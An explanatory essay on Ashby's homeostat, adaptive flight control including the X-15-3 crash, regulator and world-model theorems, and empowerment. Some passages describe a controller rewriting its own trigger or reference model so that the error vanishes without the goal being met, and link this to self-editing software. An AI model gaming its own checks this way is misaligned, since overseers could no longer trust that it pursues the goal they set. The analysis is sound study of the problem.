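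Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it responds to a small roll to the right by rolling the plane further right, and it never corrects itself. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll reached the limit, its switches would start stepping through new wirings, and the first suitable one would bring the plane level. Ashby concluded that an engineer could safely connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random. "Safely" is too strong, since the plane keeps rolling the wrong way during every failed trial. Ashby later listed this among the method's weaknesses, noting that a bad trial that lasts too long can do serious damage, while one that ends too soon may cut off a wiring that was about to succeed.

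### What the search cannot reach

In all these experiments, only the wiring adapted. The 45-degree limit, the relay and the rule for stepping stayed as Ashby had built them. The homeostat kept the same goal, which was to hold its magnets near the centre, because no switch position could alter the limit. It had no representation of this goal and no means of protecting it.

If the builder added a switch position that moved the limit from 45 degrees to beyond the magnet's furthest travel, a runaway could bring the switch to that position. The relay would then never close again, and the magnet would stay against its stop. A blind search keeps any setting that ends the search, even one that only disables the trigger. This is similar to turning down the thermostat in a cold room, which satisfies the thermostat without warming the room.

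Ashby pointed out that moving the limits of an ultrastable system changes what it seeks. If the limits on a variable move from 0 and 5 to 15 and 20, the same blind search will find wirings that hold the variable in the new range. Changing what the system senses has the same effect. Suppose a machine keeps a variable u between 0 and 10, and a sensor sets u = 5a − 20, where a is a quantity outside the machine. Then u is within its limits only while a is between 4 and 6, so the machine seeks a value of about 5. If someone changes the sensor so that u = 5a + 5, then a must lie between −1 and 1, and the machine seeks a value of about 0, even though the limits on u have not moved. So a fixed limit preserves a goal only if the link between the limit and the world is also fixed.

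A trainer can use that link deliberately. In one experiment, Ashby pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. Whenever magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which made the switches step. After two of these punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in the next two tests. The machine had learned Ashby's rule without any change to its own limits.

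An animal has no builder to set its limits, so Ashby traced them to its genes and, through them, to natural selection. He counted six things that heredity would have to specify for an animal to be ultrastable, including which variables are essential and the points at which behaviour should start to change. Those points have to lie inside the lethal limits, or the animal would die before it could try anything new. A mutation that supplied even one such point might slightly improve the chance of survival, and later mutations could add more. On this account, evolution can change an animal's limits, but the animal's own learning does not.

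Ashby described a seven-year-old girl to show what happens when a trigger is missing. She was healthy except that she felt no pain. At age one she broke and dislocated an arm without complaint, and several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Without pain to prompt a change, she did not learn to avoid the stove.

Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks in what sense a variable is essential if it can go out of bounds without causing death. Placing the triggers inside the lethal limits partly answers this, but the triggers are then distinct from what matters for survival, and something has to keep the two aligned. Di Paolo's experiment depended on such an alignment. He used artificial evolution to produce robots that moved towards light and also kept the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped a robot's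 left and right sensors, the neurons went out of bounds, their connections began to change, and the robot eventually sought the light again. None of the triggers measured progress towards the light, and the robot recovered its goal because evolution had selected for light-seeking and bounded neural activity together.

### The price of a blind search

A homeostat with four units finds a stable wiring in seconds. Ashby worked out what would happen to a much larger system, with 1,000 variables that each have one chance in two of becoming stable in any given second. If all 1,000 have to succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they can succeed one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one searches, the average wait is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If they all search at once and independently, the slowest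 of them will take about 11 seconds. (Ashby's own figures for the last two cases are 8 minutes and half a second. They do not follow from his formulas, but the correction makes no difference to his argument.)

The same arithmetic applies to a single system that must cope with many environments. Ashby supposed that a random wiring has one chance in ten of being stable in any one environment, and that finding a stable one takes a second on average. Finding a wiring that suits three environments then takes 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. Two environments are manageable. When the operator kept reversing a connection, the homeostat discarded wirings that worked for only one setting, and the second switch position it tried was stable for both.

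Larger systems are also less likely to be stable on each trial. A single variable with a random connection to itself is stable half the time, but two variables with random connections are stable only a quarter of the time. Ashby tested larger random sets by hand and concluded that one should assume a large system is unstable unless there is evidence that it is stable.

The search also has no memory. A homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another usually loses the first adaptation, and has to start over if it returns to the first environment. The homeostat doesn't improve gradually either, as a puppy does when it becomes steadier on its legs, because its first three wirings may be useless and the fourth completely successful.

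Dividing the system into independent parts solves most of these problems, because each part can keep what it has found while the others go on searching. But a system of separate parts cannot deal with an environment in which everything affects everything else. Ashby therefore looked for systems whose parts are independent only some of the time. His example was a learner driver who swerves towards the pavement whenever they change gear. With practice, changing gear stops affecting the steering, although the driver can still coordinate the two when a corner requires it.

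Ashby had also suggested a mobile homeostat that would seek bright places. In *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* (2014), Steve Battle simulated one and found that two units were enough to control the robot, even though they had no direct connection and could coordinate only through their effects on its surroundings. A viewer can swap the simulated robot's "eyes" and see whether it adapts again.

Battle then built a physical version with two motors and four light sensors. It switched to a new random wiring whenever the light fell below a minimum level, and Battle counted a wiring as stable if it lasted a full minute. The robot found many stable wirings, but many of them just made it spin on the spot. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and was more interested in one that drove the robot backwards around the lamp once every 6.7 seconds. He had more in mind than the goal he built in, which was only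 to keep the light above the minimum. Spinning meets that goal as well as orbiting does, because a robot that stays in place does not lose any light.

### How many responses, and how much knowledge

Whether 390,625 wirings are enough depends on how many different disturbances the machine has to handle. Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a lower bound on how many responses a regulator needs, assuming that the same response to two different disturbances leads to different outcomes. With six possible disturbances and three possible responses, there must be at least 6/3 = 2 different outcomes. To produce the same outcome for all six disturbances, the regulator needs six responses.

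In the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Cosma Shalizi calls the law a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. The law's assumption does not always hold. For example, the homeostat found one wiring that was stable for both settings of a connection, and so dealt with two disturbances. The law also does not help find the right response to each disturbance.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to show that a regulator needs knowledge as well as variety. In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator may choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the system's state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are.

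For the proof, suppose that on cold days an optimal regulator sometimes turns on the heater, which gives 20 °C, and sometimes leaves it off, which gives 15 °C. If it more often chose whichever outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so it cannot have been optimal. In any given state, then, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

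This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby conceded that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the rule may assign the same action to every state, in which case the "model" contains no information about the system. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A room that is always at 15 °C has zero outcome entropy, just like one that is always at 20 °C, so the theorem does not distinguish a regulator that meets its goal from one that reliably misses it.

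Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. Under suitable conditions, according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller can reject a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a working copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller needs its own oscillator at the same frequency to cancel a steady hum completely.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the 1970 theorem by changing what counts as a model. It starts with a set of joint states of agent and environment that count as good, and a smaller set inside it that the pair never leaves once it has entered. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in the smaller set, and treat that list as the agent's belief about the environment's state. Virgo and colleagues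 prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. For example, an observer can credit a doorstop that keeps a door open with the single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable states. The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and the interpretation.

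### When an agent has to know its world

More recent theorems concern how much an agent must know to succeed at many tasks without a search like the homeostat's. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told about a change in its environment and must choose well without practice. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. They prove that if the agent makes near-optimal choices for a large enough set of such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment by mixing the changes in varying proportions and recording where the agent's choice switches. The better the agent's choices, the more accurate the model. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classification, so it does not apply directly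 to a thermostat or a homeostat.

Richens and colleagues removed that restriction in 2025. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and receives goals that are sequences of up to n steps. For each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, they show how to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

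√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value when n = 101 and within 0.01 when n = 10,001. So even an agent that does only half as well as possible must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pressing a button warms a room 70 per cent of the time. The agent can bet that at most k of the next 100 presses will work or that more than k will, and its first action commits it to one bet. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 70. An observer can therefore estimate the 70 per cent from the value of k at which the agent switches, even if the agent has no explicit record of it.

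Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a model. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

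The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that far fewer goals are enough. An agent that acts at random must still encode a model if δ is below one half, although the estimates are less accurate.

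None of this rules out the homeostat, which has a single goal, cannot be given another, and searches again when its surroundings change instead of choosing well at once. An agent that does without the search needs knowledge of its environment, and that knowledge is not tied to any one goal. Richens and Everitt show that a sufficiently complete causal model of an environment is enough to find a good policy for any utility function defined over it. A model can therefore replace the homeostat's blind search, but it cannot set the goal, as the 45-degree limit does.

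## Controllers that adjust themselves while the target stays fixed

The homeostat had to search at random because it had no information about what its connections did. An engineer designing an autopilot, by contrast, knows that the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, make an aircraft roll, and roughly how the roll builds up and dies away. She does not know the exact numbers, which change with speed and altitude. Adaptive control uses this partial knowledge to adjust a controller's settings in a direction that should reduce the error.

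An adaptive controller has two feedback loops. In an adaptive autopilot, the fast loop measures the aircraft and moves the ailerons, as in any autopilot. The slower loop measures how well the fast loop is working and changes its settings, such as how far the ailerons move for a given error. In the direct form of adaptive control, the slower loop adjusts the settings directly from the error. In the indirect form, it first estimates the numbers that describe the aircraft and then calculates new settings from them. The direct form began in aircraft control, according to *Adaptive Control* (2024), and Rudolf Kalman probably introduced the indirect form in 1958, for industrial processes.

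### Following a reference model

The best-known direct method is model-reference adaptive control. *Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) illustrates it with an aircraft's roll rate, p, which depends on the aileron deflection u:

dp/dt = ap + bu.

Here a describes how the roll changes by itself, and b how strongly the ailerons act. The designer knows that b is positive but knows neither number. She describes the behaviour she wants with a second equation, the reference model, in which r is the roll rate that the pilot asks for:

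dp_m/dt = −3p_m + 3r.

The model's roll rate p_m approaches r with a time constant of a third of a second. The real aircraft should do the same, so the controller combines the measured roll rate and the pilot's command:

u = k_p p + k_r r.

Suppose that a = −1 and b = 2. Then the right settings are k_p = −1 and k_r = 1.5, because −p + 2(−p + 1.5r) = −3p + 3r. The controller cannot calculate these settings without a and b. It starts with a guess and changes both settings according to the tracking error, e = p − p_m:

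dk_p/dt = −γpe and dk_r/dt = −γre,

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. If the pilot asks for a roll to the right and the aircraft rolls right too fast, r and e are both positive. The setting k_r then falls, and the same command moves the ailerons less.

To show that this works, let g and h be the amounts by which k_p and k_r differ from their right values. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

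de/dt = −3e + b(gp + hr).

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. It is never negative, and the designer tries to show that it can never rise. A suitable one here is

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(g² + h²).

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −3e² + be(gp + hr) − be(gp + hr) = −3e².

The first two terms come from the tracking error and the third from the update rules, whose form makes the unknown parts cancel. So V never rises, and e, g and h all stay bounded. Because V cannot fall below zero, the total of 3e² over all time cannot exceed V's starting value. If the pilot's commands stay bounded, e cannot change arbitrarily fast, which rules out endless brief spikes, so the tracking error must go to zero.

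Early designers had no such guarantee. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) begins its timeline of the field in the 1950s with the MIT rule, which moves each setting in the direction that reduces the squared error. This can make the whole loop unstable. Butchart and Shackcloth published the first design based on a Lyapunov function in 1966, and Parks generalised it the same year. Full stability proofs for controllers that work in discrete time steps came only at the end of the 1970s, and they too assumed ideal conditions.

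### Good tracking with the wrong settings

The proof shows that the tracking error vanishes, but not that k_p and k_r reach their correct values. Suppose the pilot holds a constant command. Once the aircraft rolls steadily at the requested rate, p = r, and the equation requires only that k_p + k_r = 0.5. The correct values, k_p = −1 and k_r = 1.5, satisfy this, but so do k_p = 0 and k_r = 0.5. If the controller reaches the second pair, the error is zero and adaptation stops. When the pilot next changes the command, the aircraft responds three times more slowly than it should.

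The ambiguity disappears if the commands vary enough, a condition control engineers call persistent excitation. In this example, p and r must vary, within every time window of some fixed length, in a way that no wrong pair of settings could match. A steady sine wave is enough for two settings, but a controller with more settings needs more frequencies. Commands vary very little when an aircraft is cruising smoothly, so its controller may track perfectly for an hour with settings that would work badly in the next manoeuvre.

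### When the connection is backwards

The designer also had to know that b was positive. Consider a simpler controller that only has to hold a variable x at zero:

dx/dt = ax + bu, with u = −kx and dk/dt = γx².

If b is positive, the gain k rises until the feedback is strong enough, and x dies away. If b is negative, as when an engineer connects the ailerons backwards, each increase in k makes x grow faster, which increases k again. The homeostat could recover from such a reversal by stepping to another wiring, but this rule cannot change direction.

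Theorists asked whether any smooth adaptive rule could manage without knowing the sign. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that one could. His idea was to let the feedback swing between positive and negative with growing strength. One standard version is

u = N(k)x, with N(k) = k² cos k and dk/dt = x².

To see why this works, multiply the equation for x by x. The rate of change of x²/2 is then (a + bN(k))x², which equals (a + bN(k)) dk/dt. So as k rises, x²/2 changes by the area under the graph of a + bN(k). If k rose forever, the swings in this area would grow without limit in both directions, and x²/2 would eventually become negative, whatever the sign of b. Since a square can't be negative, k must level off, and x goes to zero.

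The search can drive x far from zero. If a = 1 and x starts at 0.1 with k at 0, then x peaks at about 2.1 when b = 1 and at about 7.1 when b = −1. The proof guarantees that x returns to zero but puts no useful limit on how far it goes first, and in an aircraft it could go too far.

### How adaptation makes a loop unstable

Both proofs assume that the equations describe the object exactly and that nothing else disturbs it. Suppose a constant push d, perhaps from a crosswind, acts on x in the simpler controller with b positive. Once the gain k is large, x settles near d/(bk), which is small but not zero. The gain therefore keeps rising, at the rate γd²/(b²k²). It grows roughly as the cube root of time, so the growth slows but never stops. Engineers call this parameter drift. Sensor noise has a similar effect, because the square of a noisy measurement is positive on average.

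In the simple equation drift does no harm, since more gain only reduces x further. Real objects have delays and lags that the designer left out, and these set a limit on the gain. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how serious the omission could be. Their main example has the same numbers as the roll-rate case above, with a = −1, b = 2 and the same reference model. The difference is a fast lag between the controller's command u and the deflection v that acts on the aircraft:

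d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u.

The lag lasts only a fraction of a second, and a designer might reasonably ignore it. The feedback u = −kp would be stable for every positive k if there were no lag, but a standard stability test shows that the lag makes the loop start to oscillate when k passes about 17. The oscillation starts at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second. At that frequency the aircraft's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives with its sign reversed. The right setting, k = 1, is far below the limit, but the update rules do not keep the gain there.

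Rohrs and colleagues found two inputs that could drive up the gain. One was a command that oscillated near 16.1 radians per second, where the update rules have the wrong sign. The other was a small, persistent disturbance in the measured output. With the disturbance, the controller could track well for a long time while its gain drifted, then go unstable with little warning. They traced both failures to "infinite-gain operators" in the adaptive loop, which can turn a bounded input into an unbounded output. These results had been debated for years by the time the final version of the paper appeared, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström alongside it.

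Engineers now have several ways to limit drift. A dead zone switches adaptation off whenever the error is below a threshold, so a small disturbance can no longer raise the gain. The designer has to know how large disturbances will be and accept any error below the threshold.

Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero by changing its rule to dk/dt = γx² − σk, where σ is a small positive number. This makes the controller safer in ordinary conditions, because the gain can no longer rise for ever under a constant disturbance, but the gain also decays when nothing is wrong. If a = b = 1 and there is no disturbance, the original rule brings x to zero. With leakage, x settles at a size of √(σ/γ) instead.

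Projection confines the settings to a range chosen in advance. In the Rohrs example, a cap of 10 would keep k well below 17, the value at which steady feedback fails. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proved that a form of projection makes adaptation robust to unmodelled dynamics in linear systems whose states the controller can measure. But the designer must know a range that includes good settings and excludes dangerous ones, and adaptation was supposed to replace some of that knowledge.

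Another remedy is to add test signals that make the commands richer, so that the settings converge. These signals disturb the object, and they have to stay at frequencies where the designer's equations hold, or they may cause the instability that Rohrs and colleagues described. In his theory of dual control, from the 1960s, A. A. Feldbaum treated such testing as a trade-off between controlling an object well now and learning to control it better later.

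### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. In dense air, a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply. In the thin air near the top of its highest flights, those surfaces had almost no effect, so it steered with small rocket thrusters. Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive control system flew 65 times, all on the third aircraft, the X-15-3.

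NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how a simple reference model turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired rate of rotation, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a variable gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. With enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely at almost any speed or altitude.

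The MH-96 therefore kept the gain as high as it could. It was designed to raise the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and then hold it there. A filter picked out signals near the frequency at which this oscillation would appear. A circuit compared their strength with a preset level, lowering the gain when they were stronger and letting it rise when they were weaker.

This slower loop measured oscillation, a symptom of too much gain, rather than how well the aircraft followed its model. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contain some of the same frequencies, so they lowered the gain when the loop was nowhere near instability. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so that the gain rose too far. NASA reports that on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using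 all the available movement of the tail.

The system still had a good record, with only two persistent failures in 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain version above the atmosphere and on re-entry, and noticed little difference elsewhere.

### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on a high-altitude research flight. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, a B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wing-tip pod began to arc. The probe had worked at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for the thin air of this flight. The electrical noise from the arcing lasted until 10:33:53.

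The noise repeatedly drove down the MH-96's gains. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the system also used the gain to control the automatic thrusters, switching them on when the average gain passed 90 per cent of its range and off when it fell below 60 per cent. According to Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, the noise therefore kept the thrusters off most of the time that the aircraft needed them. Adams had no indication of this in the cockpit.

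Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00, Adams rocked the wings further than planned during an experiment, and the nose began to drift right. It was 15 degrees off course when the aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a seldom-used precision mode. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the thrusters with a second stick, and he seems to have read the instrument as if it were in its normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further away. The automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been on.

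The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading. At 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams he was in "real good shape". Soon the aircraft was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin, which had begun at roughly 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound.

Adams held the controls against the spin, and at 10:34:30, after three turns, the aircraft came out of it upside down and diving at about 118,000 feet. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* judges that he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But during the spin, his large commands and the rapid rotation had masked the signals that normally reduce the gain, and the MH-96 had raised its gains to the maximum. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces regained their force, so the loop needed much less gain.

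At 10:34:37 the loop went unstable. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The gain stayed high, and the oscillation sustained itself in what engineers call a limit cycle. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. Forces exceeded 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

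### Two readings of the accident

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, look for the cause of the crash in how the MH-96 interacted with the aircraft's dynamics, and propose a controller based on Lyapunov theory as a solution. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulates the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off course, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller and the same fault, it completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that with modern controllers all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

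That conclusion goes well beyond the simulation, which tests only one fault, of a kind the new controller was designed to handle. The simulated aircraft has no thrusters, although losing them was an important step towards the spin on the real flight. The new controller allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but on the real flight they had reached the limit of how fast they could move. The work does show that a controller designed from a stability proof can survive a failure that a reconstruction of the MH-96 does not.

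NASA's later analyses attribute less of the accident to the adaptive system. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the aircraft's systems and the actions of the pilot and ground staff. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that work, conclude that the arcing probe triggered the accident. They also blame the untested equipment, the dual-purpose instrument and the failure of both the aircraft and ground control to alert Adams. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They still find that the MH-96's limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, and that the limit cycle would probably not have started if Adams had disengaged the system, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control.

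The NASA account explains more of what happened, including the thrusters and the pilot's confusion, which a better adaptation rule alone would not have fixed. But the MH-96 was still partly to blame. Its gain circuit contributed twice, first by setting the gain too low in the noise and later by leaving it too high after the spin. Thompson and Welsh had concluded something similar soon after the accident. They held that the adaptive feature was not solely responsible but could not be excused, because it was supposed to work despite such real-world complications.

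For the Space Launch System rocket, NASA engineers added a simple adaptive element to a fixed-gain controller. The element increases the controller's response when the tracking error is too large and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA (2015) reports that an F/A-18 jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories in 2013 to test the element.

### Who sets the reference

During those last 17 seconds, the MH-96 had the same target as at launch, which was to match the aircraft's rotation to the reference model's output. The gain circuit could change only how the system pursued that target. Adams supplied the commands through the stick, and the designers had fixed the model's time constants before the first flight.

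Adaptive control normally has this arrangement. Sometimes another controller supplies the reference, as when an altitude-hold autopilot sets the pitch rate that a faster loop follows, but the chain ends with a value that a person chose. The Lyapunov proof relies on this arrangement but does not enforce it. Suppose the update rules in the roll-rate example could rewrite the reference model as well as k_p and k_r. They could then set both gains to zero and change the model to dp_m/dt = −p_m. The aircraft by itself obeys dp/dt = −p, so the tracking error would decay to zero even though the pilot's stick had no effect, just as turning down the thermostat in a cold room removes the error without warming the room.

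Engineers prevent the adaptive loop from changing the reference model by placing the model outside the loop's control. Standard adaptive control theory therefore does not need to address whether a controller would keep its reference if it could choose another. Software that can edit its own files has this separation only if somebody builds it in.

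## Measuring how far a system shapes its world and is shaped by it

A timer that turns the heating on at six every morning changes the room's temperature, but the room has no effect on the timer. A thermometer responds to the room without changing it, and a thermostat both responds to the room and changes it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures both directions of influence in the same unit. It defines *empowerment* as the influence of a system's actions on its later observations, and *plasticity* as the influence of its observations on its later actions.

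### Bits and the direction of influence

The unit is the bit. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the person learns less on average. When "yes" has probability p, the average in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This gives 1 bit for p = 0.5, about 0.81 for p = 0.75, and 0 when the answer is certain.

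Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a room is warm on half of all mornings, and someone checks a log of whether the heater was on. If the log always matches the room, it removes all the uncertainty, which is one bit. If it matches on three mornings out of four, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

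The same 0.19 bits could arise because the heater warms the room or because the room's temperature controls the heater. Mutual information is symmetric and cannot separate the two. In the 1970s Hans Marko extended Claude Shannon's theory of communication to a channel in which both parties send messages, and in 1990 James Massey used this setting to define directed information. If X sends first in every round and Y replies, the directed information from X to Y over n rounds is

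I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n and the bar means "given". Each term measures how much X's messages so far help to predict Y's next message, for someone who already knows what Y has sent. If Alice announces a fair coin toss in every round and Bob repeats it, the directed information from Alice to Bob is one bit per round. From Bob to Alice it is zero, because Bob's messages do not help anyone predict the next toss.

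### Empowerment and plasticity

An agent and its environment also take turns, with an action A₁, an observation O₁, a second action A₂ and so on. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over what it will observe. A car has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one. In their version, the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance, and only the observation at the end counts. In his 2011 thesis, Philippe Capdepuy allowed the agent to respond along the way. He also distinguished *potential* empowerment, the most that any controller could achieve with the same equipment, from the *actual* influence of one particular controller.

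Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. An agent has some plasticity if, at one step or more, knowing its observations makes its action easier to predict. The heating timer has no plasticity, and neither does any other agent whose actions depend only on its own earlier actions or on how much time has passed. In a blog post, Abel (2025) traces the word to William James, who in 1890 applied it to structures that yield to an influence, though not all at once.

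Massey's measure starts at the first step and covers the same steps for both sequences. Abel and colleagues generalise it to let an experimenter choose one window of time for the observations and another for the actions. Their formula also conditions on what happened before the windows, so that an earlier event that affected both the observations and the actions is not mistaken for influence between them.

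The choice of windows can change the answer completely. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's (2026) account of a seminar by Abel, reports a discussion of language models. Within one conversation, a model's replies depend heavily on what the user has written, so its plasticity may be high. Over weeks or months, its plasticity would be zero if its weights stay the same and it keeps no notes.

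### One side's influence is the other side's response

The first main result is that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. This follows from a symmetry in the definitions, where the agent and the environment are both rules that produce the next signal from the history so far, possibly at random. The environment takes the agent's actions as input and produces the agent's observations as output. The environment's plasticity is therefore the directed information from the agent's actions to the agent's observations, which is also the definition of the agent's empowerment.

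Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's plasticity, meaning how much his play responds to hers. Likewise, an assistant's influence on a user's replies in a conversation is the same quantity as the user's plasticity.

This is close to a restatement of the definitions, and in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Abel and colleagues present it more modestly, as one measure with the direction reversed. But a useful corollary is that every agent, however capable, has zero empowerment in an environment that does not respond to actions.

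### Why the two compete

The second result limits the sum of empowerment and plasticity. It rests on a conservation law that Massey and Massey proved in 2005. For two rounds, the total mutual information between actions and observations splits into three parts:

I(A₁A₂ ; O₁O₂) = I(A₁ ; O₁) + I(O₁ ; A₂ | A₁) + I(A₁A₂ ; O₂ | O₁).

The first and third parts measure how actions influence observations, and together they make up the empowerment. The middle part measures how the first observation influences the second action, which is the plasticity. Longer exchanges split the same way, with each new signal adding one term to either the empowerment or the plasticity.

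Empowerment and plasticity therefore add up to the mutual information between the two sequences, and this can't exceed the uncertainty in either sequence alone. If the window for observations has s steps and the window for actions has t steps, then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(s log₂|O|, t log₂|A|),

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. With two of each and one shared window of ten steps, the sum is at most 10 bits. (The May 2025 version of the paper prints the lengths of the windows as b − a and d − c. Its windows include both end points, so each length should be one step more. As printed, the bound would be zero for a single step, although a light that obeys a switch can carry a full bit in one step.)

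Near this limit, an agent can gain influence over its observations only by being less influenced by them. The limit applies to a single pair of time windows, with empowerment measured from the actions in one to the observations in the other, and plasticity from those observations back to those actions. So an agent can still have high plasticity at one time and high empowerment at another. At the seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that many animals, especially humans, start life with high plasticity and low empowerment and gradually move towards the reverse.

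The limit also applies only to influence that actually passes between one agent and one environment, not to what each is capable of. For example, an agent that copies every observation would have almost one bit of plasticity per step in an unpredictable environment. In an environment that copies every action, a different agent acting at random would have one bit of empowerment per step. These capacities add up to nearly twice the limit. But when the copying agent is paired with the copying environment, they repeat the first signal forever, and plasticity and empowerment are both zero.

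### The mouse, the lights and the levers

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it is in. In room i, the lever determines the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a fair coin does, so the mouse's control over the light rises from none in room 0 to full in room n.

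The paper gives no values in bits, but they are easy to work out for a slightly simpler lever, which the mouse sets to "on" or "off" at every step. (In the original, a pull flips the light, and the coin determines the light whenever the mouse leaves the lever alone.) As an example, two mice each stay in one room. One tosses a coin to set the lever, and the other sets it to match the last light it saw.

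| Room | Chance that the lever determines the light | Empowerment of the coin-tossing mouse, bits per step | Plasticity of the copying mouse, bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle room, the lever determines the light half the time, and the two match by luck another quarter of the time. They therefore match three times in four, as in the heater log, which gives the coin-tossing mouse 0.19 bits of empowerment. The remaining 0.81 bits come from the room's own coin, and the copying mouse passes all of them on to its next actions. In the last room, the light shows only where the copying mouse put the lever, so the mouse has nothing new to respond to and leaves the lever there.

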